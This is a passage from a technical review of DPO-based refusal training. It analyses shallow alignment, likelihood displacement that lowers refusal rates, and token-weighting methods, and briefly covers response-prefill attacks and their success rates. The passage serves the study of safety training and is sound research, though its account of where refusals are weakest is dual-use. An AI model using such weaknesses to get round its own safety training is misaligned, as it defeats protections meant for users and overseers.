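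At a probability of 0.5, the suppression mostly disappears. The theorem's bound becomes $2C$, which is looser than the limit of about $1.4C$ that holds for any token, whatever the distribution. The actual push is 0.5, half the maximum. In the 60-token refusal, the deciding token's share of the push is 14 per cent if the other 59 tokens average 0.9, 3 per cent if they average 0.5, and 35 per cent if they average 0.97. The concentration theorem and the underweighting argument use the same mathematics and differ only in their assumptions about how predictable the rest of the refusal is.

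The base-model figures probably understate that predictability for DPO, because training normally starts from a model that has already been through SFT, often on similar refusals. Human-written refusals, whose tokens had low probability under Li and colleagues' model, would leave a deciding token a smaller share of the gradient than refusals in the model's own words would.

### Harm that is already settled

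Early tokens may matter for another reason, which Young (2026) derives in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* for a different objective, the expected harm of the model's own outputs plus a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens. For harmful requests this is roughly $1 - R_t$, one minus the probability of ending in refusal. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm at each position is the covariance between $h_t$ and the gradient of the next token's log-probability, taken over the tokens the model might write there. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the gradient at that position is zero.

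In expectation, Young's objective puts the whole gradient on the tokens that decide the outcome, though estimates from individual samples would be noisy. In the 60-token refusal, the 59 tokens that don't affect the outcome would receive none of the gradient, whereas DPO gives them 86 per cent of it. Once a refusal is settled, a second "cannot" gets no gradient under Young's objective, but DPO keeps raising its probability until it is predictable.

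Young also applies the conclusion to DPO. RLHF and DPO share an ideal endpoint, since Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same kind of penalised objective. But DPO learns from fixed preference pairs, and its gradient doesn't measure whether a token changes the outcome. Young's result therefore explains why RLHF might produce shallow alignment, but it is only indirect evidence about DPO.

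*ShallowDefend* provides evidence against explanations based on position alone. It finds that the divergence due to safety training peaks near the decision token, which comes after an assessment of the request. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. If early positions received strong gradients merely because they were early, the peak should have stayed at the first token. The result fits Young's account, and also fits the push formula if the decision is the least predictable part of the response.

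### Does the gradient decay with position?

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* argues that safety training weakens over the course of a response and stops before the later tokens are fully trained. It gives two reasons, both based on token position. Early tokens have shorter chains of dependencies, so their gradients are less diluted. They also influence all later predictions, so the weights that affect early tokens receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

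The argument about shorter chains would apply to a recurrent network, where the signal passes through one more step for every token. Current language models are transformers, which send each position's prediction through the same number of layers. During training, they read the earlier tokens from the recorded response instead of generating them. The loss at position 200 therefore acts on that position's logits as directly as the loss at position 1 does on its own. Attention over a longer context may change how the logits depend on the weights, but it isn't clear why this should always weaken the gradient.

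A transformer uses the same layer weights at every position, so no separate set of early weights collects the extra gradient described in the argument from influence. Information at early positions does feed later predictions, but the resulting extra terms come from the losses on later tokens and train the model to predict those tokens. The paper proposes measuring the gradient of each position's own loss term. By that measure, the paths through earlier positions count towards the later token, which has, if anything, more of these paths.

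In the paper's measurements on harmful requests from HEx-PHI, the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B falls from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 later. Too little gradient at the later positions would produce this drop, but so would a base model that already continued the response acceptably and had little to learn.

The paper uses the number of tokens that the base model still favours as an indicator of under-training, and this number also declines along the response. In harmful contexts it falls from about 45 at the first positions to 35 after position 15. If the count indicated under-training at every position, the opening would be the least well-trained part. The paper instead attributes the early count to competition between the two models' preferences, so the count has to be interpreted differently at different positions. The counts also come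 from comparing the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference between the models may be unrelated to safety.

An intervention in the same paper gives better evidence. During generation, it lowers the logits of tokens that the base model favours, in proportion to the difference between the two models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the success rate of attacks that prefill four tokens of the response from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent, while scores on most tests of general ability changed by no more than one or two points.

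Amplifying a difference can help only if the difference is useful. Safety-relevant training must therefore have had at least a weak useful effect at positions after a harmful opening. This counts against the strict version of Young's theory, which predicts that training may change late predictions incidentally, through shared weights, without making a return to refusal more likely. It supports the claim that learning at these positions is incomplete, but not the claim that distance from the start is the cause.

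### Which deciding tokens lack training

The gradient gives little reason to think that DPO neglects the opening of an ordinary refusal. The two responses first differ in the opening, and the preferred token at that point receives a push of 1 however probable it already is. The tokens that decide whether the response is a refusal also keep a large push for as long as they are unlikely. Qi and colleagues showed that even base models usually continue a refusal when given its opening. An opening could still end up under-trained if routine tokens saturate the pair's loss first, which is most plausible with a large $\beta$, long responses and refusals in an unfamiliar style.

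In a standard pair, the chosen response never returns to refusal after harmful text. The gradient therefore has no term that directly raises the probability of "However" or "cannot" after a harmful opening, and larger token weights can't add one.

The harmful answer's terms act at these positions, but they do little to make refusal more likely. Suppose that, partway through a harmful answer, the recorded next word has probability 0.6, another harmful wording has 0.3, and "However", which could begin a refusal, has 0.0001. DPO lowers the recorded word's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the other harmful wording's logit rises 3,000 times as much as that of "However". Even if training reduced the recorded word's probability to zero and the rest kept their proportions, "However" would reach only 0.00025, while the other harmful wording would reach 0.75.

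Harmful-opening augmentation supplies the missing term by adding examples where the model must refuse after harmful text is already in place. The concentration theorem doesn't apply to the return token, where the response turns from harmful text to refusal, because that token is improbable, which violates the theorem's assumption. Under SFT, a return token with probability 0.001 has a push of 0.999. If both responses in a DPO pair continue from the same harmful opening, they first differ at the return token, and its push is exactly 1.

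This full push comes from using the logarithm of the probability. As an alternative, Young proposes penalising the probability of failing to return to refusal. The penalty's effect on the logits scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of returning. At $p = 0.001$ that is about 0.001, so the penalty would barely change the logits where it is most needed unless its coefficient were very large.

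Even with such examples, a return token with probability 0.001 again gets only about 14 per cent of the push if the other 59 tokens in its refusal each have probability 0.9. Gains on those tokens can still saturate the DPO pair, and DPO's shared factor may then shrink the return token's update too soon. Extra weight on the return token could help at this stage, now that the training data contain it.

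## Why DPO can make refusals less likely

Likelihood displacement is one of several weaknesses of DPO that are unrelated to how it weights individual tokens. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while a refusal becomes less probable, as long as the harmful answer loses probability faster. Suppose the refusal's log-probability falls by 3 and the harmful answer's by 15. The margin is 12, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss for the pair is 0.002, almost the minimum, although the refusal is now 20 times less likely than before.

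Any probability the two responses lose must go to other responses. In refusal training, it may go to refusals worded differently, which does little harm, or to harmful answers.

### The response-level gradient

Zhao and colleagues analyse DPO by treating a whole response as one token with a single logit $s$. Let $r^+$ be the chosen response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $r^-$ the same ratio for the rejected response. For one pair, DPO then moves the weights in the direction

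$$\beta\,\frac{(r^-)^\beta}{(r^+)^\beta + (r^-)^\beta}\left[\nabla_\theta s(y^+) - \nabla_\theta s(y^-)\right]$$

The fraction is the shared factor from the previous section, which ends learning early once the margin is large. It depends only on the ratio of $r^-$ to $r^+$, so it shrinks just as much when the ratio falls only because the harmful answer has become less likely. In the example above, it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.0025, so DPO has almost stopped training on the pair even though it made the refusal less likely.

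Zhao and colleagues also argue that when an update raises the refusal's logit and lowers the harmful answer's, it may also raise the logit of a third response outside the pair, which then takes probability from the refusal. The loss doesn't penalise this. They present it as a possibility, and their formula doesn't show when it happens.

DPO nearly stops learning from a pair early on, which limits the drift somewhat. The fraction scales the whole update, so the pair then causes little further drift.

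Because both arguments treat a response as one token, neither shows that DPO underweights deciding tokens.

### Displacement with one-token responses

Several groups had noticed that chosen responses lose probability under DPO, and attributed this to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon and gave the first full account of it in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They began with an experiment that removed most of these factors, in which a model output one token to indicate whether it agreed with a statement. After a short SFT stage, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt, with one chosen and one rejected token.

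The table gives the chosen token's probability before training and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
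| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The displacement in the last row is harmless, since "yes" means the same as "Yes". But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to responses much worse than the chosen one, such as those with the opposite meaning. Skipping the SFT stage didn't reliably prevent displacement.

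DPO can make refusals less likely because of how a model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

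Suppose, to simplify, that the token vectors lie on one axis from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is +1, which points towards agreement. Moving the hidden embedding one unit in that direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The logit of "No" therefore rises relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit of "Yes" rises relative to both.

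DPO also adjusts the token vectors, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, the chosen token's probability could never fall if the hidden embedding stayed fixed. This counts against Ren and Sutherland's earlier explanation, the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rejected token shifts probability mainly to tokens that were already likely. Squeezing does occur, but in the linear model where Ren and Sutherland derived it, the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs it.

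Token weights would make no difference to these experiments. With one token per response, applying the same weight to both would only rescale $\beta$.

### Similar pairs

Displacement is worst when the chosen and rejected responses are similar, because whatever lowers the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches 22.5. If the chosen response loses 0.1 nats for every nat the rejected one loses, it has lost 2.5 nats by that point. If it loses 0.9 nats for every nat, it has lost about 200. An early end to learning therefore does little to protect similar pairs, because their margin grows so slowly.

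For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+, y^-) = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. In the full theory, each pair of positions has its own coefficient, which is close to zero if the model already predicts one of the two tokens with near certainty. The score sets all these coefficients to one, because most of them turned out to be positive. It therefore does not reflect how predictable individual tokens are.

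The score still predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, choosing the subsets from five points along the range of scores. Chosen responses always lost more log-probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained some in those with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, had no such relation to displacement.

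The score partly depends on response length, because hidden embeddings for different responses nearly always have positive inner products, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-normalised version for their refusal data.

### When refusal training lowered refusal rates

The refusal experiment used two chat models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from each model to every harmful request in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs, without any data on harmless requests that might have made it more likely to comply.

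On the training requests, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The drops were similar on held-out requests.

The models already refused most requests, so for over 70 per cent of them both responses were refusals, unlike the refusal-against-harm pairs described earlier. In one of Llama's pairs, the chosen response began "I cannot" and the rejected one "I can't", and both ended by offering help with something else. After training, the model complied with that request. DPO had lowered the probability of a refusal because it was slightly worse than another, much as it lowered the probability of "Never" in favour of "No". Extra weight on refusal words would make this worse, because it would also lower the probability of "can't" more strongly.

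Refusal rates fell both when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals and when they trained only on pairs of two harmful answers. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower similarity scores.

They tried three changes, and the table gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
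|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an added SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on responses from many models, labelled by people | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

The run on human-labelled responses shows that DPO doesn't always make refusals less likely. Zhao and colleagues trained on pairs that set a refusal against a harmful response, so the mechanism in Razin and colleagues' experiment is less likely to cause a collapse in refusals there.

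The last row of the table is more surprising because filtering improved the refusal rate most, even though the recorded refusals still lost 28 to 46 nats. Likelihood displacement concerns $\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, the probability of one particular wording, whereas the refusal rate estimates $R_0$, the total probability of refusing in any words. $R_0$ can rise while that wording becomes vastly less likely, if other refusals gain more probability than it loses. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a warning sign, but it isn't evidence of harm without a test of what the model writes instead.

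A clear contrast between the two responses may also make other refusals more likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of responses with a similar meaning, but hardly affected unrelated ones. If the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful, this spillover would favour other refusals. The paper also names spillover as a possible cause of displacement, so the effect of spillover depends on what the chosen response resembles.

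### Refusals after a harmful opening

Zhao and colleagues measured the probability their trained models assigned to the tokens of refusals in the training data when the refusals followed a harmful opening. Compared with the original model, DPO lowered this probability, while the SFT-based methods raised it considerably. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that DPO lowers the probability of safe tokens.

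The measurement supports that conclusion for this context, but the fall in refusal likelihood could have two causes. If the chosen refusals in training followed harmful openings, the fall is likelihood displacement in the strict sense. If they answered only the plain request, the fall is a side effect, since no term in the loss acts directly on a refusal after harmful text. Adding harmful openings to the training data made DPO more robust to prefilled responses, but it helped SFT more. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to DPO being weak at learning the preferred tokens.

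The figures are averages over many refusals at each of the first 100 positions. They mix words such as "cannot" with routine ones, so they don't show whether the figures for deciding tokens fell more than those for other tokens. Despite the fall, the DPO model complied less often than the original model when responses were prefilled. Training had presumably made it less likely to continue the harmful answer, but not more likely to produce the refusals it was trained on.

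### A won margin without good refusals

A growing margin doesn't guarantee refusals, even if the chosen response gains probability. Suppose a refusal's log-probability rises from −60 to −45 and a harmful answer's falls from −20 to −28. The margin is 23 and the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ is below 0.1, but the harmful answer is still 17 nats more likely. This failure differs from displacement because the refusal gained probability but started too far behind.

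Something similar may have happened to a Brazilian-Portuguese model with one billion parameters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts at DPO, none of which stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. One attempt paired a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer, so the two responses in each pair were clearly different. The training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. Those metrics measure how DPO ranks two recorded responses, and the model can write something else when it generates freely.

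In other cases the model keeps refusing but its refusals get worse, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained models to refuse in Hausa. After SFT alone, 32 or 45 per cent of responses to harmful requests were of medium or high quality, depending on the training data. After DPO the models still refused every harmful request and refused fewer harmless ones, but 94 to 95 per cent of the refusals were rated low quality. The paper attributes this to DPO's relative objective, which gives no incentive to write fluent Hausa. The result would be consistent with displacement of probability from good refusals to bad ones, although the ratings alone can't establish this.

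### Remedies

The most common remedy adds an SFT term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, to the DPO loss. Razin and colleagues show that for a single pair this adds

$$\lambda \left\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \right\rVert^2$$

to the rate at which the chosen response's log-probability changes. The addition is never negative, and it doesn't shrink merely because the margin has grown. Whether it outweighs the displacement depends on $\lambda$. In their refusal experiment it did, but filtering the data raised refusal rates further.

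Even with the SFT term, most of DPO's margin can still come from suppressing the rejected response. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on financial-filing tasks, using length-normalised DPO with an SFT term. The chosen responses' log-ratios stayed roughly flat, and over 96 per cent of the margin came from the rejected responses. Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term and doesn't attribute the drop in accuracy to suppression. The study also included no refusals, so it is clearer evidence of how the margin grew than of the effect on safety.

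Another approach gives the rejected response less weight. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply its log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. This is a weight on a whole response, so it leaves the balance between deciding and routine tokens unchanged. Compared with a DPO step, one step with the factor changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to

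$$(1-f)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid x),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one, so pushing less hard helps. This held for 71 per cent of the test pairs from UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. But pushing less hard usually also reduces the margin, and the recommended $f$ is close to 1. If a refusal and a harmful answer differ enough, the inner product of their gradients could be negative. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer would then raise that of the refusal, and an $f$ below 1 would reduce this benefit.

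Two proposals change the loss more fundamentally. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term designed to keep the sum of the two responses' probabilities constant. If the sum stayed exactly constant, any probability the harmful answer lost would go to the refusal. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO with other divergences, to find losses that don't drive both probabilities towards zero.

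Developers can also choose better pairs, but this may mean discarding a lot of data. Razin and colleagues found that they could keep up to 15 per cent of their pairs before refusal rates fell again. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still hold useful information, even if a loss based on the margin is the wrong way to extract it. A simpler option for refusal training is to replace the rejected refusal with a harmful answer. The pair then no longer compares two refusals, so extra weight on "cannot" could plausibly help.

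## Ways to weight tokens inside DPO

Token-weighted DPO multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight, $w_t$, before adding the log-ratios up. Let $\ell_t^+$ and $\ell_t^-$ be the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses' tokens at position $t$. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ \sum_t w_t^+ \ell_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^- \ell_t^- \right] \right)$$

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary DPO. Methods usually treat the weights as constants when they compute the gradient, so each weight multiplies its token's gradient. The weight also changes how much the token's log-ratio against the reference model counts toward the margin, which sets the factor that scales the gradient of every token in the pair.

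### Raising one token or lowering the rest

The 60-token refusal in the earlier example has one deciding token with probability 0.05 and 59 routine tokens with probability 0.9 each. For different weights, the table shows the deciding token's share of the refusal's total push and how far the shared factor has fallen from 0.5 once each routine token has gained 0.1 nats.

| Deciding token's weight | Routine tokens' weight | $\beta$ | Deciding token's share | Shared factor |
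|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 14% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.43 |
| 8.7 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.43 |

A weight of 5 on the deciding token triples its share but leaves the shared factor at 0.05, because the routine tokens still add 5.9 to the margin. If the routine tokens are instead given a weight of 0.1, they add only 0.59, and the factor stays at 0.43. Lowering the routine tokens' weight therefore stops them from making the loss small on their own, which raising the deciding token's weight can't do.

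Multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it. The fourth row keeps the ratio between weights from the third row but rescales them to average 1, as some methods do. The deciding token keeps its share of 62 per cent, but the routine tokens can saturate the pair almost as easily as in ordinary DPO. The last row uses no weights and gets the same shared factor as the third row from a smaller $\beta$, but the deciding token's share stays at 14 per cent. A fair comparison between weighted and ordinary DPO should therefore tune $\beta$ for both.

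A large weight on the deciding token also makes the pair saturate sooner as that token's probability rises. With a weight of 5, the shared factor falls to 0.05 when the token's probability has risen from 0.05 to only 0.16, even if no other token's probability has changed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* finds a related property in theory. It derives the weighted loss from a version of the RLHF objective in which $w_t$ multiplies the KL penalty on token $t$, so a heavily weighted token has to stay closer to the reference model. The paper acknowledges that this may seem counterintuitive, but argues that it protects the most important tokens from over-optimisation. That protection may be unwelcome in a model that hardly ever refuses, because the deciding token's probability still has to rise a lot.

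Weighting the refusal's tokens can't solve the problem alone, because the harmful answer can also saturate the pair. Low weights on the harmful answer's routine tokens would help, but if "Sure" keeps a weight of 1, a large enough fall in its probability can still saturate the pair by itself.

### Comparing two models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate a token's value by comparing two versions of the model, $\pi^+$, which leans towards good responses, and $\pi^-$, which leans towards bad ones. The name refers to importance sampling, a technique that reweights samples from one distribution so that they can stand in for samples from another. Their ideal data set is one in which every token has the same expected reward, so that DPO's equal weights would be right. The weights are meant to correct real data towards this ideal. If $c_t$ is the logarithm of the token's probability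 under $\pi^+$ divided by its probability under $\pi^-$, the weight is

$$w_t = k\, e^{\mu\, \text{clamp}(c_t;\, L,\, U)}$$

The clamp replaces values below $L$ with $L$ and values above $U$ with $U$. Liu and colleagues set $k = 1$, $L = -0.5$ and $U = 1.5$, with $\mu = 1$ for chosen responses and $\mu = -1$ for rejected ones. Suppose $\pi^+$ gives "cannot" a probability of 0.60 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.05. Then $c_t$ is 2.48, the clamp reduces it to 1.5, and the weight is 4.48. A word that both models give the same probability has a weight of 1.

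Unlike a list of refusal words, this estimate depends on context. After "I cannot help with that, and I", both models would probably assign a high probability to a second "cannot", so its weight would be close to 1. But the contrast also reflects differences in style, and it is uninformative after a harmful opening if neither model has learned to return to refusing.

TIS-DPO limits its weights, so it raises the weights of important tokens in the refusal much more than it lowers those of routine ones, which can't fall below 0.61. Even in the best case for the 60-token refusal, with a weight of 4.48 on the deciding token and 0.61 on the rest, the shared factor would fall to 0.14 at $\beta = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.1$, where saturation is a smaller problem.

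The two models were built in three ways. The first, which takes the least compute, gives one model two opposite system prompts, one telling it to be a harmless assistant and the other a harmful one. The second trains one copy by SFT on the chosen responses and another on the rejected ones. The third runs DPO twice, once normally and once with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

In the safety test, the trained models responded to harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of safe responses after training on each of two preference data sets, PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU) and Anthropic-HH (HH).

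| Training | Llama-2-7B, PKU | Llama-2-7B, HH | Mistral-7B, PKU | Mistral-7B, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 63.3 |
| TDPO | 75.9 | 55.9 | 82.3 | 64.8 |
| TIS-DPO, prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, two SFT models | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, two DPO models | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

TDPO, an earlier method, adds a KL term computed token by token but weights all tokens equally. It hardly improves on DPO here. TIS-DPO includes the same kind of term, but removing it lowered the Llama result on PKU only from 96.7 to 95.3 per cent, so the weights account for most of the gain. Some results are suspiciously alike. The Llama results for TDPO and the prompt-based version are identical on both data sets, and the two better versions have the same HH results for both models.

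The prompt-based version did better when the model had written the training responses itself. With such data, 68.3 per cent of its responses were safe, compared with 49.8 per cent for DPO and 81.3 per cent for the version with two DPO models. Liu and colleagues attribute its failure on the existing data sets to responses that differed too much from the model's own writing.

With all weights set to 1 and nothing else changed, Llama's rate on PKU was 74.9 per cent, about the same as with DPO. This is good evidence that the estimated weights helped, but it doesn't show that they helped by finding important tokens. The weights also change the balance between the two responses, since they can reach 4.48 in the chosen response but only 1.65 in the rejected one. Like DPO-Shift, this reduces the emphasis on suppressing the rejected response. A better control would give every token the average weight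 of its response.

Liu and colleagues also tried random weights, which they describe as lying between $L$ and $U$. Only 21 per cent of the resulting model's responses were safe. If the weights themselves ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, about a quarter were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. That would explain why random weights did so much worse than equal ones.

The paper describes no jailbreaks in the requests, so the results concern plain harmful requests. Helpfulness scores on the Alpaca instructions hardly changed, but few of those instructions resemble harmful requests closely enough to reveal over-refusal.

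SePO also contrasts two models when training on general preferences. Zhao and colleagues take the weights for their refusal loss, W-DOOR, from a ratio of two models' probabilities.

### Weighting by position

D2PO weights tokens only by their position, with weights that decay along the response, so it needs no second model. The simplest such rule is geometric, $w_t = \gamma^{t-1}$ with $\gamma$ below 1. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and the deciding token comes second, as in "I cannot", its share of the push in the 60-token refusal rises from 14 to 33 per cent. After the routine tokens' gains, the shared factor is 0.29 instead of 0.05. Position is therefore a reasonable guide to the deciding token in an ordinary refusal, and using it takes almost no computation.

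Position decay is a poor guide when the model must return to refusal later in a response. After 40 harmful tokens, the first token of the return has a weight of only 0.13. If both responses in the pair start with the same harmful opening, the terms for the opening cancel and every remaining token has a weight of 0.13 or less. The return token keeps its share within the pair, but the pair starts with about an eighth of an ordinary pair's influence on the model. Position decay therefore gives the least training to the deciding tokens that probably need it most. Counting positions from the end of the harmful opening would solve this.

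### Attention, distances and influence

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* derives token weights from the reference model's attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it makes a prediction. The method prompts the reference model to give a one-token verdict on which of two responses is better, then measures the last-layer attention from that verdict to each token of both responses. It averages these values over two runs with the responses in opposite orders, then rescales them to average 1 within each response. This takes two extra forward passes per pair and no extra training.

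The rescaled weights can be very uneven. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the token with the most attention received about 9 per cent of it on average, in responses that averaged 357 tokens, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 33. The method therefore redistributes the push across tokens and does little against saturation. At the paper's $\beta$ of 0.005, the 60-token refusal would hardly saturate anyway.

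It is uncertain whether this method would give high weights to the tokens that decide whether a response is a refusal. The most heavily weighted tokens include "No" and the first parts of "doesn't" and "wouldn't", so "cannot" might well score highly. But the method resets the weight of a response's first token to 1, because transformers attend strongly to the first token whatever its content and responses in the training data usually began with unimportant phrases. In refusal training, the first token may be what distinguishes a refusal starting with "I" from a compliant response starting with "Sure". The judging prompt also covers general quality and would need to cover safety.

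The paper tested the method only on instruction following. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 60.8 per cent when trained with the method, against 49.0 with DPO. On Arena-Hard, it scored 52.1 with the method and 54.0 with DPO.

OTPO computes weights from the distances between the hidden embeddings of tokens in the two responses. A rule of this kind that favours tokens with a close match in the other response will give more weight to phrases that a refusal and a harmful answer share. AAO lowers the weights of such tokens, which suits refusal better. However, it compares the fixed vectors of vocabulary entries, so it can't distinguish a "cannot" that decides the outcome from one that repeats it.

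TI-DPO is closer to the definition of a deciding token. According to Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) in *GAW-PO*, its weights use the size of a gradient that measures how strongly the output depends on each token. But a token could strongly influence the output without affecting whether the model refuses. The idea has also not worked well in comparisons by other groups. On AlpacaEval, TI-DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 35.4 per cent, far below DPO and only slightly above the 33.6 per cent of the model before training.

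### Agreement with the chosen response

GAW-PO, a method from Dutulescu and colleagues, changes only the token weights in the rejected response. A rejected response may contain correct facts or useful phrasing, and DPO lowers their probability along with everything else. GAW-PO therefore estimates whether penalising a token would harm the chosen response.

For each rejected token, it computes $g_t^-$, the gradient that would make the token more likely. It takes the inner product of this with the gradient for the paired chosen response, and with the average gradient over all chosen responses in the data. The score $s_t$ is the larger of the two, and the weight is

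$$w_t^- = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A high score means that lowering the token's probability would also make the chosen response less likely, so the token gets a low weight. The analysis of DPO-Shift uses the same kind of inner product for whole responses.

Dividing by the largest score keeps the fraction between −1 and 1, so the weights all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves the overall weight of the rejected response, and individual token weights differ by a factor of up to 2.7. Dutulescu and colleagues report that random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so how the weight is distributed among tokens helps beyond the overall reduction.

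This addresses likelihood displacement more than the neglect of deciding tokens, because all tokens in the refusal keep a weight of 1 and the 59 routine ones can still saturate the pair. GAW-PO also rescales each token's gradient in the chosen response, so that tokens the model already predicts confidently count about as much as surprising ones. In the 60-token refusal, this would reduce the deciding token's contribution from 14 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The scores would then mostly measure agreement with the refusal's routine text.

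The experiments covered mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, but not safety. At $\beta = 0.1$, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 over 11 tests, compared with 41.0 for DPO, 41.3 for TIS-DPO and 40.9 for TI-DPO. The difference was much larger at small $\beta$. At 0.002, ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.8. This matters for refusal training because lowering $\beta$ is the obvious alternative to weighting for avoiding saturation, and a small $\beta$ may be usable only if the rejected response is penalised selectively. Computing the weights for 209,000 pairs took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, although later runs on the same data can reuse them.

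### Ranks within a batch

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, designed their weights for preference data with wrong labels. They show that the ideal weight for a token, under an upper bound on the error from such labels, falls with the chance that the label is wrong and with the size of the token's gradient. Neither is cheap to obtain, so PORT uses the ranks of token probabilities within a training batch. If $F_t^+$ and $F_t^-$ are the percentile ranks of the chosen and rejected tokens at position $t$, both tokens get the weight

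$$w_t = \gamma \exp\left(-\rho\,(F_t^- - F_t^+)\right)$$

The method adds little computation because the ranks come from probabilities that training already computes. The ranks are only a rough substitute for the quantity they replace, with which they have a correlation of 0.45. With the paper's settings, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weights range from 1.11 to 2.02. Every token therefore counts more than in DPO, much as if $\beta$ were about 1.5 times larger. The differences between tokens are modest.

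PORT's rule does the opposite of what refusal training needs. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 and "Sure" a probability of 0.50, PORT lowers the weight because the label may be wrong. But if the pair is correctly labelled, these probabilities show that the model has yet to learn to refuse. The rule also matches tokens by position, which means little once the two responses have diverged.

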